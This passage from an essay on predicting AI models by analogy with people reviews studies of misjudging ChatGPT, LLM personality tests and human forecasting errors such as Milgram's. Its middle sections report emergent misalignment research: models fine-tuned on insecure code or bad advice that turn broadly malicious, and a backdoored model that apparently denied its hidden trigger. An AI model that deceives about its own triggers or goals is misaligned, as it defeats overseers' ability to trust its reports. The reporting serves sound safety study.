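|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Forecast for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success | about 80% | about 80% |

People overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. As the problems got harder, forecasts for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as forecasts for people. But the most optimistic tenth of those who predicted people gave forecasts that fell almost as gently as those for ChatGPT, so much of the difference in slope may come from a belief that computers are good at mathematics rather than from an allowance for how ChatGPT differs from people.

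Forecasters also interpreted ChatGPT's answers as a teacher would interpret a pupil's. When one problem was 80 percentage points harder than another, seeing ChatGPT solve the harder one raised their forecast by about 13 points more than seeing it solve the easier one. Seeing it fail the easier one lowered their forecast by about 6 points more than seeing it fail the harder one. Both adjustments make sense for pupils, but they did not help forecasters predict ChatGPT's performance.

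The forecasts for ChatGPT matched its actual performance somewhat, but much less closely than the forecasts for people matched theirs. The leading models of 2026 would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so the same test would now reveal little. Dreyfuss and Raux claimed only that AI and people find different things difficult, not that GPT-3.5's record would last. Leading models still make mistakes on the trivial questions about coffee mugs and neon signs, which suggests that this difference remains.

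### Making the system seem less human

If projection comes from thinking of the system as a person, presenting it as less like a person should reduce the error. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of mathematics problems, chosen so that people did better than the AI on one and worse on the other. People succeeded 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both.

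Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, either to a person or to the AI, and found out after each whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose between the person and the AI for ten more problems of each kind. One group of 59 saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers, and their instructions described its behaviour in the active voice. The other 58 saw a "black box" with no references to anything human, and their instructions used the passive voice.

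| Final choice | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| People for the easy set, AI for the hard set | 55% | 73% |

The second choice is best, with an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI was a common mistake, but the loss was fairly small, since its expected score is 13.2. Dreyfuss and Raux explain the mistake with the same idea of general ability. Someone who sees the AI beat people at hard problems concludes that it is cleverer than people, and so must beat them at easy problems too.

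The experiment changed the name, the typing and the wording together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. The groups were also small, and the result for the best choice was barely statistically significant. Still, the participants had 60 chances to learn how good the AI was at each kind of problem, and the human-like presentation seems to have made them learn less.

### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

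Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to put the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

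The researchers collected pairs of real mistakes like this, which parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed the more reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expectant parents and the stranger ones to another 454. The stranger mistakes reduced confidence in Dewey's performance by 80% more, and trust in it by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to some parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) went on to use it.

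Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as an error, because parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would probably answer many other questions badly, but Dewey didn't. However, all the mistakes came from one chatbot. If several chatbots were available, those that made strange mistakes might be worse, and distrusting them would then be reasonable. The experiment shows that people judge the mistakes by a human standard, but it doesn't show that this standard is a bad guide for choosing between systems.

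### Questionnaires and behaviour

People's descriptions of their own personality help predict how they will behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) examined whether the same is true of language models. They used one standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation, which is roughly self-control.

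The models' questionnaire answers looked rather human. Post-trained models gave more stable answers than their base models, and the correlations between their traits were more like those in people. For example, higher self-regulation scores went with higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism. From the questionnaires alone, one might reasonably have concluded that post-training had given the models personalities.

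Han and colleagues then tested twelve post-trained models on versions of classic psychological tasks. They wanted to see whether a model's traits predicted its behaviour in the direction found in people, whereas the CogGym experiments compared models' judgements with people's. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking, in which the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. Another measured stereotyping by having the model pair names from different social groups with good or bad words. A third compared the model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it reviewed those answers. The last was based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. The model answered a moral dilemma, then got the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

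Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better when the researchers counted all the links:

| Model | Links in the human direction |
|---|---|
| Smaller Llama and Qwen models | 43–50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 82% |

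Only the last of these was clearly better than chance. It could be an early sign that the human pattern appears in larger models, or the one good result expected by chance among twelve. Han and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which now lead most benchmarks.

Their comparison also differs slightly from the one psychologists make with people. Psychologists compare many individuals, some of whom are much more cautious than others. Han and colleagues looked for links within each model, across 27 runs that differed only in the default instructions, the amount of randomness and the random seed. That is more like testing one person 27 times and checking whether they turn over fewer cards on the days when they tick "cautious". Most people would probably show only a weak link.

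Another experiment partly answers this objection by making the differences larger. Instructing models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness on the questionnaire but had little or no consistent effect on whether they gave in to the user's opinion. Instructions to show self-regulation likewise changed their questionnaire answers but not how they played the card game. So a forecaster shouldn't expect a model to act on a trait just because it claims the trait when told to. The right human comparison would be people told to act agreeable, who might also change their questionnaire answers but keep their opinions about a moral dilemma.

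### Asking a model about itself

Models can describe their behaviour more accurately when training has produced it. Owain Evans, who leads the group that discovered emergent misalignment, described two such experiments to AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety. In one, his group fine-tuned models on examples in which a risky option was always chosen over a safe one, such as an even chance of $100 over a certain $50. The examples never mentioned a taste for risk, but the models described themselves as risk-takers when the researchers asked them to describe themselves.

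The other experiment compared a model's predictions about itself with an outside observer's. The researchers trained a model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would continue a series of numbers with an odd or even number. They trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of question, models usually predicted themselves better than the other models predicted them. Accuracy was very roughly 40%, where guessing would have given 20%.

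That is a modest success for the human analogy, since people also know things about themselves that an observer can't learn from their past behaviour. But the questions were narrow. The models failed to predict whether a film review they were about to write would be favourable, though Evans's group didn't try this for long. Evans also stressed that success on narrow questions is a long way from a model reporting its own goals. The experiment used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, and GPT-4 did better.

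Asking a model about itself, as one might ask a person, also led the group to discover emergent misalignment, which no theory had prompted them to look for. They had trained a model on insecure code to find out whether it would know that its code was insecure, and it did. When they asked it to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, it gave itself a much lower score than the original model did. Jan Betley wondered whether the low score was accurate, so he asked the model unrelated questions, such as whom it would invite to dinner, and got some appalling answers. Evans first suspected that training had just broken the model.

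The same method worked badly on a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Other models with hidden triggers tended to admit they had one, but this model tended to deny it, and its answers changed when the researchers threatened it with penalties for lying. Evans thinks it was probably being deceptive. A forecaster who relies on a model's reports about itself can therefore be misled, just as an interviewer can be misled by a person who lies.

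### A result that experts did not expect

Before publishing, Evans's group surveyed people to see whether they could predict emergent misalignment. Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey" and that the respondents, who didn't know the group already had the result, did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the respondents as experts and the survey as pre-registered, meaning the group fixed its plan in advance.

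The error in a forecast of no change would depend on the questions asked. Betley, Tan and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a set of questions they had fixed in advance, the model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 follow-up, argued that the smaller figure, 5.7% for the model trained on insecure code, was unremarkable. A version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests had scored 5.2% on the same questions. That is a fair point about the original questions, but the follow-up's results make the effect harder to dismiss. Its models, trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, mostly on other subjects.

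The survey is better evidence about experts than about human analogies, because nobody knows how the respondents reached their answers. Some may have thought of a programmer who cuts corners at work and is kind at home, while others may have reasoned from earlier experience with fine-tuning without thinking of a person. The survey does show that the explanation based on character, which seems natural now, didn't come readily to people who had to predict the result.

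Even with that explanation, some details would have been hard to predict. Evans told AXRP that when the researchers repeated the question about dinner guests, the model sometimes chose the architects of the Holocaust and sometimes chose Gandhi and Martin Luther King. A person who admired the first group would be unlikely to then invite the second. The model also behaved worse when a prompt resembled its training data, for example when the prompt asked for the answer as code. Someone who predicted that the model would turn into a villain would have been right that its behavior would get worse, but would have expected it to be more consistent.

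### Which models the character forecast fits

Predictions based on character seem to work better for larger models in the same family. The supplement to the later *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports that insecure code affected GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o and had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. It suggests that a model has to infer the malicious intention behind the code, and that weak models can't. But the follow-up found the effect in a model with only half a billion weights when it used advice instead of code. Bad intentions may be easier to recognise in bad medical advice than in a flawed program. Gemma models were harder to misalign than Qwen and Llama models of similar size, which nobody could have predicted by thinking about people.

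Tests on newer models suggest that a forecast has to specify how a model will be misaligned as well as whether it will be. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It argues that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in entirely different ways. If a forecaster predicted a deceptive model and got a merely reckless one, the overall rate could make the forecast look correct, even though the two models would need different precautions.

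Some apparent changes of character may also have mundane causes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, much like the quick recovery after 120 secure programs in the OpenAI experiment. Much of this effect came from the length of the replies, which differed between the good and bad examples. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A forecaster who took the quick recovery as a sign that the model had been good underneath would have mistaken what was largely an effect of reply length for evidence of character.

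## How well people predict people in unusual situations

A forecaster who misjudges a network may have misjudged people first, as the shop owner might misjudge complaints clerks. People rarely check whether the analogy's prediction about humans is right, perhaps because everyone has a lifetime of practice at predicting other people.

Psychologists test how well people predict behavior in unusual situations by describing a situation to one group, asking what people would do in it, and then putting a second group in that situation. The errors range from small to enormous, so a forecaster needs to know which situations produce the enormous ones.

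### The shock generator

Stanley Milgram ran the most famous of these tests at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, and described the first version in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Forty men, including postal clerks, teachers and labourers, came to what they thought was a study of memory. Each drew lots with an accountant who worked for Milgram and was posing as another volunteer. The draw was rigged so that the participant was always the "teacher" and the accountant was always the "learner", who was strapped into a chair in the next room.

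Whenever the learner got a word pair wrong, the teacher had to give him an electric shock, each one 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The labels on the machine ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The shocks were fake, except for a real 45-volt sample that each teacher received beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

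Milgram gave 14 Yale psychology students a detailed description of his obedience experiment and asked how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave in it. On average they expected 1.2 of the 100 to go all the way to 450 volts, and the most pessimistic student said 3. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men went all the way, and nobody stopped before 300 volts.

In the next version, the teacher could hear the learner, who grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150 and screamed at 285. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that psychiatrists expected most people to stop at 150 volts, 4% to reach 300, and about one in a thousand to give the highest shock. Twenty-five of the forty participants gave the highest shock.

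The psychiatrists were right about what makes people stop. When Dominic Packer later analysed eight of Milgram's conditions, he found that those who refused were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. But the psychiatrists greatly overestimated how many people would refuse. In another condition, Milgram let 40 teachers choose any shock level they liked, and only two (5%) went past 300 volts. That is close to what the psychiatrists had forecast for people under orders, so the psychiatrists seem to have predicted what people would want to do and largely ignored the experimenter's influence.

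Like the students, observers who watched through one-way mirrors expected much less obedience than there was, even though they knew every detail of the experiment. Milgram thought the students might have predicted badly because they were far from the laboratory and a description couldn't convey what it was like, but that can't be the whole explanation if the observers made the same mistake.

### What Milgram's critics dispute

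Forecasters and participants may not have been thinking about the same situation. The forecasters were asked about a person who believes he is torturing a stranger. A participant who suspected a trick faced a much easier choice, so his obedience wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

Most participants in the first version seem to have believed in the shocks. On average, they rated the pain of the last few at 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14. Milgram's later questionnaire, which covered the whole series of experiments, gave weaker evidence of belief. In his 1974 book he reported that 56.1% of participants had fully believed the shocks were painful. The figure was 62.5% among those who defied the experimenter and 47.9% among those who obeyed. These percentages imply that about 37% of the people who fully believed had obeyed, compared with about 44% of everyone who replied. So belief probably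 reduced obedience, but 37% is still hundreds of times the psychiatrists' figure. People who had obeyed also had a reason to say afterwards that they had seen through the deception.

Another criticism is that participants faced more pressure than Milgram reported. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, mention troubling discrepancies between his public account and what happened. Recordings show that the experimenter sometimes kept pressing people well after the fourth prod. If forecasters read about a milder procedure than the one participants went through, the description caused some of their error.

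Later researchers have repeated only part of the procedure, for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped his Californian participants at 150 volts and found that 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's who had continued past that point. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a machine with ten switches, and 72 of 80 people pressed them all. Blass (1999) reviewed the earlier replications and found no sign that obedience had changed over the years. Burger's result contradicts the psychiatrists' prediction that most people would stop at 150 volts, although nobody knows how many of his participants would have reached 450.

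The popular lesson that people will obey almost any order fares worse. Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the end. The rate varied enormously:

| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Somebody else presses the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, within hearing | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
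| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the teacher to carry on alone | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

An article in Scientific American argues that Milgram's experiments are as much about disobedience as about obedience, since apparently small details could reverse what people did. Burger's recordings support this view. None of his participants continued after hearing the fourth prod, the only one that is plainly an order. Some psychologists conclude that Milgram's participants were cooperating with a scientific project they believed in, rather than submitting to commands.

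This makes the experiments less bleak, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. Someone who learned the result of the first version and expected about 65% obedience in every other version would have been wrong by 55 percentage points for the one in which two other teachers refused. People may still be able to rank such situations by how much obedience they produce. Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith (2012) asked psychologists and students to judge from descriptions of 15 conditions how strongly a teacher would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Both groups' judgements correlated closely with the obedience rates, though the psychologists may have remembered some of the results.

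### A letter recommending a harmful study

Milgram's participants had a stern man standing behind them. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) removed much of that pressure. At the Free University in Amsterdam, an experimenter told 149 students about a planned study of sensory deprivation, in which earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message urging friends to take part, without mentioning the dangers, and then left the room. Forms from the university's research ethics committee and a mailbox were nearby for anyone who wanted to report the study.

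The researchers described the situation to 138 other students and asked them what they would do themselves and what the typical student at their university would do.

| | Writes the message | Refuses | Reports the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for oneself | 4% | 32% | 65% |
| Forecast for a typical student | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| What students did | 77% | 14% | 9% |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the forecasters read a description that listed the options, while the participants had to notice the forms and realise what they were for. Reading the words "report it to the committee" makes it easy to imagine reporting. But people who encounter real wrongdoing, like the participants, seldom get a list of options. These figures are also a reason to doubt the forecast about the bookkeeper who finds fraud.

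A forecaster can't correct for this just by assuming that people obey. In *Defying Unjust Authority* (2010), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo ordered participants to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed a test, and only 30% made them all. More than 90% did in the 1980s Utrecht experiments on which they modelled the procedure. The Utrecht victim, unlike the later one, was supposedly applying for a job, which one might have expected to make people kinder.

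### Forecasts of one's own conduct

Many human analogies start with someone asking what they would do in the network's place. Milgram also asked people what they themselves would do in his experiment. According to Myers's psychology textbook, most were sure they would stop soon after the learner first showed pain.

People commonly rate themselves as kinder than their peers, which could mean that they think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, set out to discover which, and found that forecasts for others were considerably more accurate. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives figures from several such studies:

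| | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

People who overestimate their own virtue can still make informative forecasts about themselves, because those who say they will vote are more likely to vote than those who say they won't. But in one of the voting studies, Dunning found that strangers who knew five facts about a person's interest in the election did almost as well. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with what people did, compared with 0.51 for people's forecasts about themselves.

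Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, tested a less familiar and more threatening situation than those involving charity flowers and elections. They asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. They told the women to write how they would react, not how they should. Then they advertised a research job and had male interviewers ask 25 real applicants the same questions.

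| | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
| Leave the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Confront the interviewer rudely | 12% | 0% |
| Feel angry | 27% | 16% |
| Feel afraid | 2% | 40% |

The gap is too large to be chance, even with only 25 applicants. If just 11% of all applicants would refuse a question, about 19 in 20 groups of that size would include at least one refusal. The two groups also differed in other ways, since the applicants were older on average and wanted the job. But wanting the job is part of the situation, and the women who imagined the interview knew it was a job interview.

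Every woman answered every question in the interview, which nobody would have predicted from the imagined responses alone. About a third did politely ask why the interviewer wanted to know, mostly at the end, when he invited questions.

Kerry Kawakami and colleagues (2009) found a similar gap in reactions to racism. Yong (2009) describes their experiment in *People overestimate their reactions to racism*. A black actor bumped a white actor's knee while leaving a waiting room, and in some trials the white actor then made a racist remark to the participant. When participants had to choose one of the actors as a partner for a word task, 63% of those who had been in the room chose the white actor. Only 10–20% of people who had just heard about the scene expected to choose him. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists* gives somewhat different figures, but the gap is more than 40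 points in both accounts. It also reports that more than half of the participants were not white, and that these participants were as likely as white participants to choose the white actor.

These forecasts are too flattering, but others are too pessimistic. In *The Zoom solution*, people found a video conversation with a political opponent less stressful and much more enjoyable than they had predicted. Sociologists who study disasters have found that crowds seldom panic, although most people expect them to. A forecaster therefore can't fix these errors just by always predicting somewhat worse behavior.

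People's tendency to predict their own behavior too favorably may also depend on culture. In *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008) found that people from collectivist cultures, which stress duties to the group, generally predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from individualist ones. In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca said how many sweets they would give to other children. A week later, Dunning writes, the Spanish children gave about as many as they had predicted, while the British children gave far fewer.

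### Why the forecasts fail

*The Person and the Situation* (1991), by Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, argues that people explain behaviour mainly by character and overlook the circumstances. One of its examples is an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) at Princeton Theological Seminary. Theology students walking to another building to give a talk passed a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether they helped.

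Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982) asked people to predict how passers-by would behave in scenes similar to the seminary experiment. Participants expected being in a hurry to make little difference. Telling people about the experiment changed their predictions only slightly.

That last result is an example of a second failing, the neglect of base rates. A base rate is how often something happens in the relevant group. Nisbett and Eugene Borgida (1975) told students about an experiment in which a man seemed to have a seizure and most participants helped slowly or not at all. The students then watched interviews with two of the participants and guessed what each had done. Like students who hadn't been told the results, they expected both to have helped quickly. The interviews revealed almost nothing relevant, but the students seem to have given more weight to the participants' pleasant appearance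 than to the statistics.

Epley and Dunning, however, found that participants used base rates fairly readily when predicting other people but mostly ignored them when predicting themselves. People may rely less on base rates when they feel they know more about the individual. A forecaster has only the base rate for an anonymous student, but also has an impression of the face and manner of a student they have seen interviewed. When predicting themselves, they can draw on their own thoughts and feelings.

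The harassment experiment points to a third cause: people can't easily imagine the state they will be in. Women who imagined the interview expected to feel angry, and those who expected more anger were more likely to predict that they would confront the man. In the real interviews, anger had no significant relationship with confrontation, but the more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to confront him (a correlation of −0.40). The women who imagined the interview had linked feeling to action sensibly but predicted the wrong feeling. The economist George Loewenstein uses the term "empathy gap" for this kind of mistake, in which people in a calm state misjudge what they would do in a heated one.

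More vivid descriptions may not make people's predictions more accurate. Kawakami's group showed some forecasters a film of the waiting room from the participant's point of view. These forecasters still had no actual stranger waiting for their reply, and only 17% of them expected to choose the white man.

*The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice* (Szekeres, Halperin and colleagues, 2023) describes a more practical obstacle. Participants watched an online game in which one player unfairly eliminated a member of a minority and then sent the participant a prejudiced message. In one of the four experiments, 66% of people said they would object, but 24% of those who received the message did. People with stronger egalitarian values were more likely to say they would object, but no more likely to do it. Part of the reason seems to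 be that people who received the message didn't know what to write, which people don't have to work out when they only predict that they would object.

### Traits and situations

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel asked whether character matters at all, given how much circumstances do. He reviewed decades of research and concluded that the correlation between a personality measure and what people do in a particular situation seldom exceeds about 0.3. Some of his evidence came from a 1920s study of thousands of American schoolchildren, in which cheating on one kind of test was only weakly related to cheating, lying or stealing elsewhere.

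A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in behaviour ($0.3^2 = 0.09$), but it can still be useful. Suppose half of a group is honest by some measure, and half of the group returns a lost wallet. With a correlation of 0.3, 65% of the honest half return it, compared with 35% of the others. That difference would be worth knowing before lending someone money, but a forecaster who relied on the measure would still be wrong for about one person in three.

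David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) pointed out that nobody had measured the effects of situations and traits on the same scale, although many psychologists took Mischel to have shown that situations, not traits, govern behaviour. They converted the effects of situations in some of the classic experiments, including hurry at the seminary and the learner's distance in Milgram's laboratory, into correlations of about 0.36 to 0.42. A later survey of a century of social psychology found an average effect of 0.21. So the situations in the classic experiments influenced behaviour somewhat more than a typical trait does, and ordinary situations influence it about as much or less.

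Seymour Epstein offered the other main defence of traits, which was that Mischel's critics and followers alike were looking at single acts. A single act depends on mood, chance and circumstances that cancel out over many occasions. If any two of a person's acts have a correlation of $r$, then the average of $k$ such acts has a correlation with the average of another $k$ of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

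If the correlation between single acts is $r = 0.2$, one act is a poor predictor of another, but the averages of two sets of 25 acts have a correlation of 0.86. A colleague's general punctuality can therefore be very predictable even if nobody can predict whether she will be late on Tuesday.

Most psychologists now accept both points. Mischel came to argue that people are consistent in how they respond to particular kinds of situations. For example, one child at a summer camp might reliably turn aggressive when adults scolded him but not when other children teased him, while another might do the reverse. A forecaster who knew these patterns could predict the children's behavior much better than one who knew only how aggressive each child was on average.

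The same problem affects attempts to predict behaviour from people's answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether they would kill one person to save five. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, reports rather mixed evidence that these answers predict real moral conduct. It also notes that many of the studies compared one answer with one act, a comparison we would expect to fail given Epstein's arithmetic.

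The dispute matters to the premise that people can predict people mainly because analogies usually concern one act in one situation. "An honest person would own up" is a reasonable summary of behavior across many occasions but a weak forecast of behavior on any particular one. Knowing that situations matter doesn't help either, unless the forecaster knows which feature of the situation will affect behavior. In the Amsterdam study, none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured distinguished the students who obeyed from those who refused or reported.

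### Can experts do better?

Milgram's psychiatrists were experts on people but not on this kind of experiment. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) gave a fairer test to 208 academics who study behaviour. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, with different incentives, such as a payment per hundred points, a donation to charity, or a comparison with other workers. The academics saw the results for three of the incentives and forecast the results for the other 15.

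The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Professors did no better than junior academics, and highly cited researchers did no better than others. People without expertise gave less accurate numbers but ranked the incentives just as well.

An average can beat nearly everyone who contributed to it because individual errors partly cancel out. If $t$ is the true value, $f_i$ are the forecasts and $\bar f$ is their average, then

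$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \overline{(f_i - t)^2} - \overline{(f_i - \bar f)^2},$$

where the long bars also mark averages over forecasters. The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree, so the more they disagree, the more averaging helps. It did almost nothing for Milgram's students, who all gave figures between 0% and 3% when the truth was 65%. Their agreement made the forecast look reliable, and it was really a sign that they were all making the same mistake.

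Experts have also done well at predicting which published findings will replicate. In 2018 a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 gave a significant result in the original direction. Researchers who bet beforehand on which findings would replicate were mostly right.

Social scientists have done worse at predicting change in society. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) invited teams of them to forecast polarisation, life satisfaction, prejudice and similar measures in the United States, month by month for a year. The forecasting began in 2020, during the pandemic. On average, the teams were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of the general public or simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a measure would stay at its historical average. Teams that used past data and simple models did better than the others, which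 is further evidence that base rates improve predictions.

Experts find it especially hard to predict which intervention will work best in a megastudy, which tests many interventions at once on the same population. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tried 54 programmes to get some 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Just under half of the programmes increased visits by a statistically significant amount. The most successful one gave members a small bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Neither behavioural scientists nor other judges correctly predicted which programmes would work best. In a 2022 study of text messages about flu vaccination, experts and the public again failed to predict the most effective message, which told patients that a vaccine was waiting for them.

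Exercise and vaccination are ordinary, so the strangeness of the situation can't explain these failures. The interventions were similar and had effects of similar size, which made them hard to rank. Someone who ranks them badly may still know roughly how often people go to the gym.

### Where people predict people well

Most social life depends on correct predictions that nobody notices. Drivers expect oncoming cars to stay on their side of the road, and a shopkeeper who gives credit expects most customers to pay. People can also predict strangers who have something to gain by deceiving them. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) replicated parts of a well-known experiment on this. Participants talked briefly before playing a prisoner's dilemma, then predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance.

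Psychology journals are a poor guide to how often people correctly forecast behavior in unusual situations, because an experiment that turns out as everybody expected is hard to publish and even less likely to become famous. Milgram's obedience experiment became famous because the forecasts of its result were so wrong. We can conclude from the known failures that large errors happen, but not what share of forecasts about people are that bad.

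People sometimes take situations into account when predicting others, even if they ignore them when predicting themselves. Balcetis and Dunning described a scene to students in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. In reality, 50% of people who were alone helped to pick them up, compared with 23% of those in a group of three. Students put their own chance of helping at about 90% in either case, but put other students' chance at 72% alone and 50% in a group. *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two more experiments, one in which a bad mood reduced donations and another in which anonymity increased cheating. Students predicted both effects on others, though they underestimated them, and said that neither would affect themselves.

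So people understand some situational pressures, at least when they think about others. This conflicts with a strong reading of Ross and Nisbett, in which people see only character. It is easier to reconcile with the seminary experiment if people know about some pressures but not others. Students have often stood in a group while nobody moved, but few have observed how many people walk past a sick man when they are late.

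The students' jigsaw forecasts were still far from the real figures. They correctly predicted that people would help less in a group than alone, and their estimate of the fall was close, at 22 percentage points when the real fall was 27. But they overestimated how many people would help, by 22 points for people alone and by 27 points for people in a group, half of whom they expected to help. In proportion, they expected the group to reduce helping by about a third, when the actual reduction was more than half.

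### What "unusual" has to mean

Rarity alone doesn't make people hard to predict. If a giraffe appeared in a supermarket car park, it's easy to predict that shoppers would take photographs of it. People can also be wrong about what they would do in a routine situation, such as a job interview. In the harassment experiment, two-thirds of the women who imagined the interview expected to do something that none of the real applicants did.

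The size of the errors suggests a better definition of an unusual situation, as one that forecasters have rarely seen other people face. Forecasts about other people were 3 to 13 points too high for daffodils, voting and the prisoner's dilemma, and 22 to 27 points too high for the jigsaw pieces. They were 58 points too low for students asked to write the dishonest message, and 62 points too low for Milgram's participants. Students have seen plenty of their friends vote or not vote. Hardly anyone has seen many people receive an improper request from a researcher, and those who have received one themselves know only how they responded.

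For prediction, a situation is unusual if the forecaster has no good record of how people behave under its pressures. Errors are largest when those pressures push against what people want or believe is right, and when they work through a state the forecaster isn't in, such as fear or confusion. Without such a conflict, a forecaster can do quite well by considering what people want, as the psychiatrists unintentionally did for teachers who could choose the shock level.

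People can predict behavior in unusual situations much better if they use a record of how others behaved in similar ones. Anyone who knows Milgram's result for a learner in the next room can predict Burger's fairly well, and DellaVigna and Pope's academics had three results to start from. But a record applies only to the extent that the pressures stay the same, and Milgram's own conditions show that a small change can make it misleading. For some of a network's circumstances, such as retraining, there is no human record.

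## What human unpredictability means for forecasts about networks

A forecaster who reasons from people to a network can go wrong twice, once about the people and once about whether the network will do as they do. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the shop's model will grant an improper refund, simple arithmetic combines the two risks. Let $a$ be the chance that the forecast about people is right, and $b$ the chance that the network does what people do. The final forecast is right if both steps are right. It is also right if both are wrong, because with only two outcomes the second mistake undoes the first. If the two are independent, the chance of a right forecast is

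$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(b-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.8$, this is $0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62$. Each premise sounds fairly safe, yet the forecast beats a coin flip by only 12 percentage points, and 6 of the 62 points come from mistakes that happened to cancel. Other values give these chances of a right forecast:

| Forecast about people is right | Network does as people do 60% of the time | 80% | 95% |
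|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 38% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% | 68% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% | 86% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

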